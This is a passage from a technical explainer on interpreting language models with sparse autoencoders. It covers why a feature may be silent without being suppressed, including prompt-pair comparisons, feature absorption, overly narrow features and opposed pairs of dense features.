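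Comparing with a second prompt requires some idea of what to vary, but it shortens the list of candidates considerably. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used sparse autoencoders for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 425,984 features in total, and compared pairs of prompts from six tasks. The names might be swapped, for example, or the answer options reordered. They scored features by the difference in activation between the prompts, as in sparse feature circuits, so only features that differed could get a nonzero score. About 10,700 to 31,100 features differed per example, or 2.5 to 7.3% of the total.

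The candidates can include features that are silent on the first prompt. But several thousand are still too many to inspect, and most probably reflect superficial differences between the prompts. Li and Subramani keep the highest-scoring 10%, which leaves between 1,000 and 3,100.

Averaging over many examples can shorten the list further, but it can also remove the features that matter. On the task of choosing between two names, 256 features were among the top 10% in at least half of the examples. Setting all of them to zero left the model's accuracy at 100%, but setting each example's own top 10% to zero reduced the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example. If suppressors of names vary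 in the same way, an analyst has to look for them one prompt at a time.

The test itself is also unsuitable for silent features, because setting them to zero changes nothing.

### When a narrower feature fires instead

Any of these searches can find a feature that does not fire even though the concept it seems to represent is present. In that case, the feature is silent because of how the dictionary divides up the model's activations, not because the model has suppressed anything.

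In *feature absorption*, a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities that does not fire on New York or Los Angeles, because those cities have their own features.

The sparsity penalty gives training a reason to produce such gaps. Suppose the model represents "U.S. city" as (1, 0) and what is special about New York as (0, 1), so that Chicago is roughly (1, 0) and New York is (1, 1). A dictionary can describe New York in two ways:

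| Description of New York | Activations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "U.S. city" plus "special to New York" | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| A single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both reproduce the vector exactly, but the single feature gives a lower loss. For this to work, the "U.S. city" feature has to stay off for New York. Its input weights can do this by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 1 for Chicago and 0 for New York.

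The "U.S. city" feature is active on a prompt about Chicago and turns off on one about New York, but the model's own vector for New York still contains the full "U.S. city" component, and later layers can use it. To an analyst comparing the two prompts, this looks just like suppression, because a negative weight explains why the feature turns off. The feature even meets the definition of encoded absence, since adding what is special about New York lowers its activation. The analyst can check whether the component is still present by measuring the model's activation along the general feature's output vector, which gives 1 for both cities here.

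Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although many features promote the word. The model may therefore be about to write "during" even when one of these features is silent. The features became more specific as the dictionary grew, so this probably happens more often with larger dictionaries.

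### Opposed pairs of features

A different kind of misleading silence affects features that fire very often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. Many of them come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A sparse autoencoder's features cannot be negative, so it needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If p is that quantity, and we ignore thresholds, the pair is

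F₁ = ReLU(p),  F₂ = ReLU(−p)

| p | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, F₁ is silent and F₂ is active. The two never fire together, but F₂ does not suppress F₁. Both depend on the same number, p, and removing F₂'s contribution would bring p to 0, which would leave F₁ at 0 as well. F₁'s silence rules out a positive p, but F₂'s activation also does that and gives the size of p, so a graph that includes only active features loses no information here.

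Sun and colleagues detect these pairs from the weights. For each feature, they compare its input and output vectors with those of every other feature and take the largest product of the two similarities:

score of feature i = max over j of [cos(inputᵢ, inputⱼ) · cos(outputᵢ, outputⱼ)]

If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Two nearly identical features would also score high, but none were found. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, so an analyst could identify the opposing pairs before a search and treat each pair as a single unit with a sign.

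The pairs do not seem to be an accident of training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the frequent features from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, hardly any frequent features appeared. Removing the directions of the same number of rarer features did not have this effect.

For some pairs, the meaning of the sign depends on the text. In the middle layers, the active partner often switches when the topic changes. One pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one partner or the other and asked a second language model which partner's examples the output resembled. For this pair, the second model was undecided in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from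 other texts. An analyst who labels such a feature from a collection of unrelated passages would therefore have little idea what it means when the feature does not fire in a particular text.
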